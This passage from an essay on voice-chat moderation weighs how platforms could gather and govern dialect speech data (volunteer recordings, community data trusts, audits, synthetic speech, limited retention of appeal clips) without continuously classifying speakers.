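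Those recordings can come from volunteers who describe their own speech, though volunteers reading or chatting for a study may not sound like people in the middle of a match. Howard's collection shows how a community institution can control who uses such data. Lin and colleagues propose formal versions of this arrangement. For example, data trusts would let contributors keep control over consent, and in audits the developer would test its model where the community holds the recordings. They also suggest synthetic speech, which would expose no real person but might lose the details of pronunciation that cause the errors.

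The objection applies most strongly to separate thresholds for dialects, which would require the platform to classify every speaker continuously. Google's method used its classifier to choose clips for training and testing, and the finished recognizer does not need to label anyone. Reviewers can likewise judge a clip without recording the player's dialect. For appeals, a platform could keep only flagged or reported clips, and only until the deadline for challenging the decision. Even those clips may contain the voices of teammates who are not involved in the dispute.
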